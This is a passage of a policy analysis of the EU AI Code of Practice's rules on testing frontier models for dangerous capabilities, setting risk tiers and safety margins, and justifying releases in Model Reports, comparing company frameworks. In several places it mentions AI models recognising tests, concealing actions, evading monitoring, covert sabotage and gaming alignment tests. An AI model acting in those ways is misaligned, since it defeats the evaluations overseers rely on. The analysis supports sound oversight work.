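The first test still provides some evidence about the safeguards, which stopped the model on 14 tasks. But this evidence supports the claim that safeguards prevent misuse, not the claim that the model lacks the capability, and Appendix 3.3 would require the developer to test the safeguards against people trying to get round them.

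Scores on real tests have moved by even more. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, better elicitation raised performance on one set of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%. The model turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta had been wrong to think its tests ruled them out. The same review reports that Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

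### A standard that rises

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A policy brief from the think tank interface explains the choice of such broad wording. Specific rules could have become obsolete before they took effect, and European standards bodies can take years to write technical standards. The Code's own key terms are also broad:

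- **Best practice** is what providers of systemic risk models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks at a given time.
- **State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that ...".
- **Appropriate** means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the developer uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

A developer therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors run the same one. The standard also rises as research advances, without anyone amending the Code. For example, a hacking test that was good enough in 2025 might fall short in 2026 if it doesn't use newly published scaffolding that doubles models' scores.

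It is much less clear when a new method becomes part of the standard. The scaffolding might count on the day of publication or only once others have confirmed that it works, and it might not count if it costs a hundred times as much to run. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to settle such questions. It proposes three criteria: the method should be technically feasible, its benefits should justify its burden, and independent experts should be able to scrutinise it. Under this proposal, the AI Office would assess candidate methods with help from the Act's scientific panel and announce the results.

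This seems a good proposal, mainly because developers would know the standard before they ran their tests. A drawback of the scrutiny criterion is that it could exclude some of the best elicitation methods, which leading developers may keep secret. But a regulator can hardly hold other companies to a method that only one company has seen.

For some risks, there may be no forefront of testing methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra is concerned with what models might try to do, which is harder to test than what they can do. The Code expects developers to assess both when relevant to the risk.

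In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter asked the AI Office to provide continuing guidance on how to comply as the field develops, and suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years. Meanwhile, each developer makes the first judgment about what counts as state of the art, and must record its reasons and give them to the AI Office on request.

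### When a developer can use a simpler method

Under Recital (a) of the Code, signatories will often need state-of-the-art measures, but a simpler method is enough if it allows them to rule out systemic risk "conclusively". The Code gives no example of such a method.

Some capabilities are easy to rule out. A model that produces only video cannot type commands into a computer, so its developer should not need elaborate scaffolding to rule out autonomous hacking. The same model might still be able to manipulate people, and the developer would have to test for that properly.

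A harder case is the "rule-out" test, which checks for a basic skill that any dangerous model would need. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes one developer's reasoning that models lacking certain basic hacking skills are "unlikely" to run operations on their own or give experts meaningful help. This argument works only if the skill is necessary and the model lacks it. Showing that the model lacks it requires good elicitation, which is much of the work the developer hoped to avoid by using the test. The quoted reasoning also concludes only that these outcomes are "unlikely", which is a lower standard than "conclusively" ruling them out.

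Rule-out tests are also of little use for the strongest models, which tend to pass them, as Mythos 5.1 did in biology. The exception is more useful for a model well behind the frontier.

It is also uncertain whether the exception applies to capability tests. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3.2 both require "at least" the state of the art and mention no exception. On a strict reading, the recital helps interpret only the parts of the Code that call for "appropriate" measures. A developer could reply that the recitals also call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so it makes little sense to run an expensive test when a cheap one has settled the matter.

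The strict reading fits the text better. The recitals also endorse the precautionary principle, particularly where poor data prevents a complete assessment, which makes it hard to treat a gap in the evidence as conclusive. In practice the two readings may rarely lead to different results, because few tests that take little effort could conclusively rule out a risk from a frontier model.

### How developers' own tests compare

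The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* (November 2025) compared what eight developers had published against the elicitation duty in Appendix 3.2. Only three had reported anything relevant. Given its date, the comparison is a baseline rather than a description of current practice.

| Technique | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
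|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts or computing time | Cyber, weapons and alignment tests | Cyber and AI self-improvement tests | Cyber, AI research and deception tests |
| Scaffolding | Cyber tests | Used, but tests not specified | Cyber, AI research and deception tests |
| Tools | Weapons and cyber tests | Cyber tests | Cyber tests |
| Improved prompts | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Weapons and cyber tests |
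| Version without refusal training | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | Not listed |

The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all read "Not Mentioned". None of the other three clearly records fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself, which is one of the Code's examples. The comparison covers only published information, and some of these companies may have done more than they reported.

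Published reports also lack the detail outsiders need to judge the testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. All of them fell short in providing sample test questions and detailed lists of elicitation conditions. Without those conditions, a reader cannot tell whether a model lacks an ability or was given too few tokens to show it.

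The duty to match attackers is also a weak point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they justify that their elicitation is comprehensive enough to match what attackers would do. One framework scored 50%. It listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but did not connect them to any analysis of how hard attackers would try.

There was little public sign of improvement by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

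Two of the low scorers, Mistral and xAI, have signed the safety chapter, but their grades do not show that either broke it. The grades combine six indicators rather than measuring elicitation alone, and a developer may give the AI Office test results that it never publishes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also covers evidence only up to 3 June, two months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules.

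Public evidence is scarcest for Chinese models. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes how the research firm SemiAnalysis studied 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and many of the 857 are probably too small or too old for the EU's systemic risk rules. None of the nine companies has signed the Code.

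## Risk tiers, safety margins and the decision that a risk is acceptable

A developer needs more than a test score to decide whether it may release a model. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, the developer compares its findings with criteria in its Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and manages serious risks. It may proceed only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. At this stage, for example, a developer that found its model solved 38% of a set of hacking tasks might conclude that the model is below the threshold.

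### What the developer must define

Measure 4.1 requires criteria for every systemic risk the developer has identified. Four "specified" risks are always on the list, and Samwald and colleagues define them in Appendix 1.4:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to obtain or much more harmful
- loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
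- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

For each of these, the developer must define systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer may add other measures, such as a model's tendency to deceive. For a risk outside the four, the developer may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

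The Framework must also explain how the tiers lead to a decision and justify why using them that way keeps the risk acceptable. A developer whose hacking tier starts at 50% on some test, for example, has to connect that figure to real-world harm, using risk scenarios and an estimate of the harm's likelihood and severity. The Code accepts estimates as loose as a single word, such as "moderate", so even a precisely defined tier may depend on a rough judgment about harm.

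The Framework must outline the safeguards the developer would need at each tier, and a model that reaches a tier can still be acceptable to release if those safeguards work. Concluding that a model is below a tier usually benefits the developer because it can then do without that tier's safeguards. The developer must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

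The developer must judge the overall risk as well as each separate risk, but the Code gives no method for combining them into an overall judgement. Suppose a model had a 1% chance per year of contributing to a disaster by each of four independent routes. The chance of it contributing to at least one disaster in a year would be 3.9%. A developer that considers 1% acceptable for each risk could still find 3.9% too high for the model as a whole.

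### When the developer may proceed

Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable again from the start.

The same duty to act applies when the risks are acceptable today but the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be. This matters for models just below a threshold, because users and developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of a model after its release.

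### The safety margin

When the developer compares its results with the tier, it must include a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and accounts for three sources of uncertainty.

The uncertainties a safety margin should cover include changes in the sources of the risk, such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment. They also include weaknesses in the assessment itself, for which the Code gives the examples of under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer whose earlier tests repeatedly gave scores that were too low should expect the same this time.

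The remaining source is the failure of safeguards, which people may circumvent, disable or subvert. This hardly affects a claim that rests only on the model's inability, but it matters a great deal if the developer also relies on safeguards. A filter with a 99% chance of stopping each independent attempt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

The Code gives no formula for the margin and no minimum size. It also doesn't explain how to combine the different kinds of uncertainty.

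### An invented example: the same score on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer's Framework starts a cyber risk tier at 50% success on a set of 200 hacking tasks. Its new model solves 76 of them, or 38%.

The developer first allows for sampling error, since a different 200 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or about 3.4 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 6.7 points. The developer then allows for under-elicitation. Its last three models scored 2, 4 and 9 points higher when it retested them with better prompts and tools, so it adds the average gain of 5 points. Adding both margins to the 38% score gives 49.7%, which puts the model just below the tier.

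A colleague points out that the company plans to give the model new tools within six months, which should add another 3 points. That brings the total to 52.7%, so the developer now has to treat the model as having reached the tier.

Other choices would also have changed the result:

| How the developer sets the margin | Score with margin | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 44.7% | Below |
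| Sampling error and the average elicitation gap | 49.7% | Below |
| The same, plus expected improvement | 52.7% | Over |
| Sampling error and the largest past elicitation gap | 53.7% | Over |
| Sampling error and average gap combined as independent errors, plus expected improvement | 49.4% | Below |
| Sampling error, average gap and expected improvement, with the same 38% score on 1,000 tasks | 49.0% | Below |

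The row on independent errors combines them in a standard way, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, √(6.7² + 5²), which gives about 8.4 rather than 11.7. This method suits errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Under-elicitation only lowers scores, so adding the 5 points in full is more cautious and, here, easier to defend.

Running more tasks is the best way to reduce the margin, because it removes real uncertainty. If the score stayed at 38%, about 570 tasks would bring the total below 50%, even with the expected improvement included. More tasks would not correct for poor elicitation, and the 5-point allowance may be far too small, since the error in Meta's cyber tests was much larger.

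Measure 4.2 makes it difficult for the developer to leave out the 3 points, because a developer that expects the model to cross the line soon must act before proceeding anyway. The developer has more freedom in the other choices. The Code requires it to give details of its margins in the Model Report but does not expressly require it to fix their size before seeing the score, so a developer that settles its method afterwards can choose the row it prefers.

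### A sample Framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a Framework that developers could adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It draws mainly on the Code, but METR doesn't promise that it fully complies, and doesn't regard it as state of the art or as enough to make the risks acceptable. It is still a useful illustration of what a measurable tier could look like.

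A model reaches the sample's lower cyber tier if, after proper elicitation, it can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would need refusal training, filters, monitoring for misuse, and identity checks for users who want its advanced hacking abilities. At the higher tier, the challenges would take the expert 40 hours, and only highly vetted users could have access to those abilities.

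For biological weapons, METR compares a model with existing models instead of setting a fixed score. It notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google treated Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as possibly having reached the relevant level. Under the sample, any model with similar benchmark results is presumed to have reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicates otherwise. A developer claiming that such a model lacks the capability must therefore produce that evidence.

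The sample is much vaguer about safety margins, repeating the Code's three sources of uncertainty without giving any figures. It also leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank. On overall risk, an earlier version from August 2025 cited several published methods, one of which sets limits such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

### How developers define their thresholds

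OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the public summary of its Framework under the Code and its framework under California's law. It sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control, and leaves nuclear and radiological threats for further research. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

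Anthropic also has two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers, serves for California's law and "other regulatory requirements", according to *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets voluntary thresholds. Anthropic applied these thresholds in its CB-1 and CB-2 decisions on Mythos 5.1, so they show how the company reasons, but they are not necessarily the tiers it relies on under the Code.

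| | OpenAI | Anthropic's voluntary policy | METR's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Meaningful help for novices with a basic technical background, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background | Expert-level guidance that makes non-experts much more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill over 100 people |
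| Novel weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human help | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be hundreds, compared with a world that has only the best models of 2023 | Left for the developer to add |
| Advanced autonomy or AI research | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Completes 40-hour machine learning projects with 50% reliability, or more than doubles researchers' speed |

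Thresholds that sound similar can use quite different baselines. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Both choices prevent a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because other dangerous models are already available. The 2021 baseline is stricter because it also counts any help that models could already give by 2023.

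METR and Anthropic also define doubling differently. METR's test is whether AI development speeds up as much as it would if every researcher worked twice as fast. Anthropic asks whether progress itself has doubled, and notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. METR's tier would therefore probably be reached first.

Most of the company thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", so it is doubtful that they are measurable in the Code's sense. OpenAI sets in advance the test results that would indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but its public summary doesn't list them. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its compliance Framework will be hard to reconcile with the Code if it takes the same approach.

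A precise tier also has a weakness. METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real harm. A developer could state exactly how a model performed on 40-hour tasks and still know little about whether criminals could use it to shut down a power grid. The best tiers would probably combine a description of the feared ability with test results that create a presumption, as METR's biological tier does.

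A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. This definition closely matches the "Critical" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which GPT-6 Astra met later in the year. If Astra also reached the highest tier, the May document has no cyber tier above the company's models, and OpenAI has to write one.

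Harmful manipulation is the least developed area. OpenAI publishes no tier for it, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign may depend more on thousands of fake accounts than on how persuasive the model is in laboratory tests. But the Code allows developers to omit tiers only for risks outside its four specified risks, which include harmful manipulation, and monitoring after release cannot support a decision that the developer must make before release. The fuller version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain a tier.

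Google DeepMind has a "critical capability level" for manipulation. The company uses this term for a level of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe the manipulation level as the ability to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The definition contains no number, but it gives testers a specific ability to look for.

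### Results that neither show nor exclude a capability

None of these companies is known to publish a numerical safety margin. How they act when the evidence is unclear matters more in practice.

OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. As an example of a safety margin, it says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model lacks the capability. But OpenAI is describing past practice and does not promise to do the same every time. It also makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", so the outcome depends heavily on how much evidence it requires before it considers a capability ruled out.

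Anthropic had two weapons thresholds for Mythos 5.1. It resolved its doubts about CB-1 by assuming that the model had reached it, but for CB-2 it weighed the mixed evidence and judged that the model was below the threshold. If it had asked in both cases only whether it could rule the capability out, it might have decided that the model had reached CB-2 as well. The difference in approach matters less if the same safeguards apply above and below the threshold.

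The *Responsible Scaling Policy* also states that when sabotage by an AI system first becomes plausible, a developer's argument that it won't happen may rely heavily on the system's limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to exclude, Anthropic expects developers to need other evidence, such as monitoring and signs that the system has no tendency to deceive.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, which sit below the critical levels and give an earlier warning. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reaching one leads to assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes such a level for stealth and situational awareness, abilities that could help a model recognise a test or conceal its actions. An intermediate level works somewhat like a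 safety margin, because a small error in a score no longer makes the difference between full precautions and none. It does not replace a margin, because the developer can misjudge the lower level too.

### Who decides what is acceptable

The main objection to this system is that developers write the thresholds they are judged by. CSET points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although other people may tolerate less. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to set the tier high and keep the safety margin small.

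The Code only partly prevents developers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release, although CSET argues that having to set their criteria in advance stops them. A developer must finalise its Framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but the Code sets no such interval for later updates. When a developer changes its Framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. A late change would therefore leave a record, but the office might not receive the new version until after the release.

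Thresholds can change between versions of a policy. In the August 2025 version of METR's sample, the tier for automated AI research started at projects that take experts eight hours. By November it started at 40 hours. METR was revising an example rather than a commitment, and may have had good reasons. But if a company made the same change as its models approached the eight-hour mark, a model that would have reached the tier would instead fall below it.

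Anthropic's voluntary policy has changed more fundamentally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

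Measure 4.2 leaves less room for this argument because it concerns the risks from the developer's own model and makes no exception for a developer whose competitors are less careful. A signatory could try to include competition in its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify to the AI Office treating a risk as acceptable because another developer is also taking it.

Another reply to the objection is that the Framework, like the tests, must be state of the art, so a developer cannot excuse a lenient tier by pointing to its competitors. The developer must also review the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate. These duties improve on the practice CSET described in July 2025, when almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk.

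The reply is strongest on methods. Researchers can show that one way of measuring hacking ability is better than another, or that a safety margin leaves out a known source of error. Their findings can't settle whether a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe is acceptable, because that depends on who bears the risk, who benefits and how much danger people will tolerate. The AI Office can ask for a better justification, but the Code gives it no figure to judge the answer against.

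Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Under the Code, the developer decides for itself whether its argument is good enough to justify releasing the model.

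## How the conclusion must be justified in an EU Model Report

A developer that has signed the Code must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, or Model Report. Commitment 7 requires this whether the developer relies on safeguards or on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. The Code lets the detail vary with the risk, but a developer must still explain its decision even if it found the model to be below a threshold.

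The Code requires a developer to write its case whether or not its model crosses a threshold, but voluntary policies have sometimes worked differently. Anthropic's policy required a written case about the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals once a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, though it added a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out.

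### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to contain:

1. a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins
2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
3. a description of how the developer decided to proceed, including any part that governments, other outsiders or independent external evaluators played

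In the invented example, the model solved 38% of 200 hacking tasks, and the risk tier started at 50%. To report that the model is below the tier, the developer would have to disclose its allowances for sampling error and under-elicitation. It should also explain why it used the average gap from past tests rather than the largest, which would have put the model in the tier. With these numbers, the AI Office can redo the calculation and see how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

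The office has also commented on the justification that competitors are already releasing risky models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a July 2026 meeting with signatories, the office stressed that developers should use "marginal-risk clauses" only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. These clauses let a developer change its safety approach in response to such competitors. A developer that relies on one should therefore expect to explain what made its situation exceptional.

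### Why the conditions matter most

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability can prove false without the developer noticing. Someone may find a way to draw out the ability even if the model hasn't changed, and the developer may not see this because it never installed the monitoring it would have needed at a higher tier. A safeguard failure is often more visible, for example when someone posts a jailbreak online.

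A list of conditions tells the developer what to watch for. In the hacking example, the list could include:

- the release of the new tools that the developer expects to add 3 points
- a retest that beats the original score by more than the 5 points allowed for under-elicitation
- a newly published technique that sharply raises the scores of similar models

The developer could recognise each of these when it happened. A condition such as "the model becomes significantly more capable" is much less useful, because the developer would have to repeat its tests to find out whether it had been met.

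One of the Code's grounds for updating a Model Report is that a listed condition has come true, so a developer that lists few or vague conditions has fewer clear occasions to revisit its justification. The Code sets no minimum number of conditions and no standard for how precise they must be.

### The evidence file

Measure 7.3 requires the developer to supply the evidence behind its justification. Samwald and colleagues wrote the measure as a list of contents without explaining what the AI Office should look for, but most items would expose a particular weakness in a negative result.

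| What the developer must include | What the AI Office could detect |
|---|---|
| All test results relevant to understanding the risks, with the tasks and scoring methods | Scoring that counts refusals as failures; gaps where the developer ran no test for an important part of a risk scenario |
| How it elicited the model | Too few attempts, no fine-tuning, or a smaller budget than attackers would have |
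| How scores compare with human baselines, where applicable | A claim that the model is "below expert level" when the experts had far more time or better tools |
| How scores compare across model versions and test settings | Scores still rising with more computing time, which suggests that testing stopped too early |
| The risk with safeguards in place, compared with the risk when the model is fully elicited | A safeguard claim presented as an inability claim |
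| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Refusals, software crashes, cut-off answers and grading mistakes |
| The access and resources that testers received | A rushed test, or a team that never had the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | An upgrade likely to carry the model over the threshold |

The comparison with the fully elicited model is particularly useful for distinguishing inability claims from safeguard claims. If a model lacks an ability, the risk should be low with or without safeguards. If the risk is high without them, the developer is relying on the safeguards, even if it claims inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains a safeguard claim about known biological and chemical weapons and an inability claim about novel ones. The comparison should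 therefore show a large difference in risk for known weapons and a small one for novel weapons.

Five samples are enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. In the invented test of 40 hacking tasks, the model refused or hit a filter on 14, and five tasks drawn at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one of those. The test software crashed on only three tasks, and the chance of including at least one of them would be 34%.

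A small random sample can easily miss rare successes. If a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, five random samples will include a success less than 10% of the time. The office would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to provide a "sufficiently large number" of samples if the office asks. The developer must also hand over any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, so a single alarming success should be included even if the random draw missed it. But the developer draws the samples, so the office has to trust that the draw was random.

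The developer must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes this as a major advance, because companies typically compared test scores with thresholds and did not estimate the risk. The estimate matters even when a model falls below a threshold, because the model can still make an attack somewhat more likely.

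Even a complete Model Report may be hard to compare with another company's. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ between providers. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological tasks, and recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a named response. A standard format would let the AI Office tell whether two developers that both report "no significant help" mean the same thing.

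GovAI also points out that evaluations have mostly focused on standard releases, with less consistent coverage of trusted access programmes, which place fewer restrictions on approved users. Measure 7.1 already requires developers to describe each version of a model and how the versions differ in safeguards and risks.

### Records kept for later

Under Measure 10.1, the developer must keep further records and give them to the AI Office on request. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its safeguards, its use in AI products, and its evaluations, with their strategies and results. The developer must update the records and keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If someone discovers a dangerous capability in 2030, for example, the AI Office could still request records of how the developer tested for it in 2026.

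The developer must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. It does not have to store this information in one place and may compile it when the office asks. The ten-year rule appears before this duty in the text, and it is unclear whether it also applies to these records. That is unfortunate, because these records would be the best evidence of why a developer stopped testing when it did.

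Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what providers choose. Currently, a provider asked for its "key decisions" decides which ones were key. With a shared taxonomy, the office could ask every provider the same questions, such as why it stopped trying to raise a score.

### Delivery before release, without approval

The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The developer does not need the office's approval and may release the model the same day it delivers the report.

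If the developer uses the good-faith extension of up to 15 business days, it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons required by Measure 7.2 and information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique, but it need not contain the evidence file. During the extension, the office may have the developer's argument but none of the results, elicitation details or samples needed to check it, while people are already using the model.

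The office's ability to act on the report depends on its powers and on having enough qualified people to read it. In the statement the Future of Life Institute published with the Code in July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also worried that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Someone in that role could use one report's account of a new elicitation technique to question the low scores in another.

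### When the developer must update the report

A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Measure 7.6 gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will do so.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
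- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have undermined the original tests or materially improved the available testing methods.

Improvements in testing are especially relevant to inability claims. When a new testing technique comes out, a developer may have to reopen its assessment even if it has not changed its model. If so, it must repeat the full risk assessment, but it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate.

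A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change. In other cases it should finish both within a "reasonable amount of time", for which the Code gives no figure. A developer that learns of a new way to draw out a dangerous ability could therefore leave the model on the market while it investigates, unless the risk is no longer acceptable and Measure 4.2 requires it to act. Once the developer has approved the update, it has five business days to give the office access, although the 15-day extension can also apply.

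New evidence can weaken an earlier conclusion. In its September system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, having previously rated it very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The Code counts near misses, so incidents like these could be grounds for an update even if they caused no harm.

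Developers must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The rule may have little effect on developers that release models quickly. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 in September, so the older model might no longer have counted among Anthropic's most capable by the time an update was due. The rule matters more for a developer that spends a year improving the same flagship model.

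### The full report and the public summary

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For example, an American developer that tested a model using classified nuclear information might have to withhold some results. The office must handle the report under the AI Act's confidentiality rules.

Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but the developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not expressly require the summary to include the safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would fail, or how the developer made its decision.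 A reader could therefore learn that a model is below a threshold without learning by how much.

Even so, AI Frontiers considers the summaries a significant improvement, because in July 2025 several companies had published no safety framework and many model cards left out safety evaluations. That is a fair judgment of the starting point, but the summaries' omissions matter more for inability claims than for safeguards. Outside researchers can try to break safeguards using the released product, but they usually cannot test what a model could do without them.

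### A published system card checked against Measure 7.2

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 is one of the more detailed public documents of its kind. Anthropic did not write it as an EU Model Report, so gaps in it do not show that the company has broken the Code. The comparison below uses the executive summary's passage on chemical and biological risk, and its passages on other risks where relevant.

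| Required by Measure 7.2 | What Anthropic published | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed justification | The model cannot functionally replace the rare experts who are the limiting factor in developing novel weapons; Anthropic holds this judgment "with some uncertainty" | How much weight the company gave to each test and reviewer |
| Safety margins | None stated for the CB-2 judgment; a "wider safety margin" for cyber safeguards | How far below CB-2 the company thinks the model is |
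| Conditions under which the justification would fail | None stated for the CB-2 judgment | Whether the company gave the AI Office such a list |
| How the company decided | "We judge" | Who made the decision and whether anyone disagreed |
| Input from outsiders | METR's tests of automated AI research agreed with the company's assessment; no outside tester named for CB-2 | Whether any outsider influenced the decision to release |

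The justification is the strongest part. The main text of the card supports it with test scores, expert ratings and a frank account of where the model did well. The "wider safety margin" means that Anthropic's cyber filters block some harmless requests as a precaution. It does not help with CB-2, because it does not show how much error the company allowed for when it compared the model's abilities with a threshold.

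Readers can infer some of the missing conditions. Anthropic's CB-2 judgment rests on weaknesses that human reviewers saw, so it would be in doubt if better prompting or software fixed them. The company's August risk report comes closer to what the Code requires, but for a different risk. In the section on misaligned models, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability claim. It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that they might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. The possibility of a sudden change is close to a condition in the Code's sense. The other two limitations are doubts about whether the claim is true now, and the company would still need to name the evidence that would change its mind.

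The same report describes a review process for models before internal use and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This gives readers more information about how the company reached its conclusion, but Claude's review is not an independent check because the company developed Claude.

Some outside reviewers have seen evidence that the public has not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists non-public evidence from METR's earlier review: five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The contents list that Anthropic published for the February report also includes an appendix whose title and text are both redacted, so readers do not know its subject.

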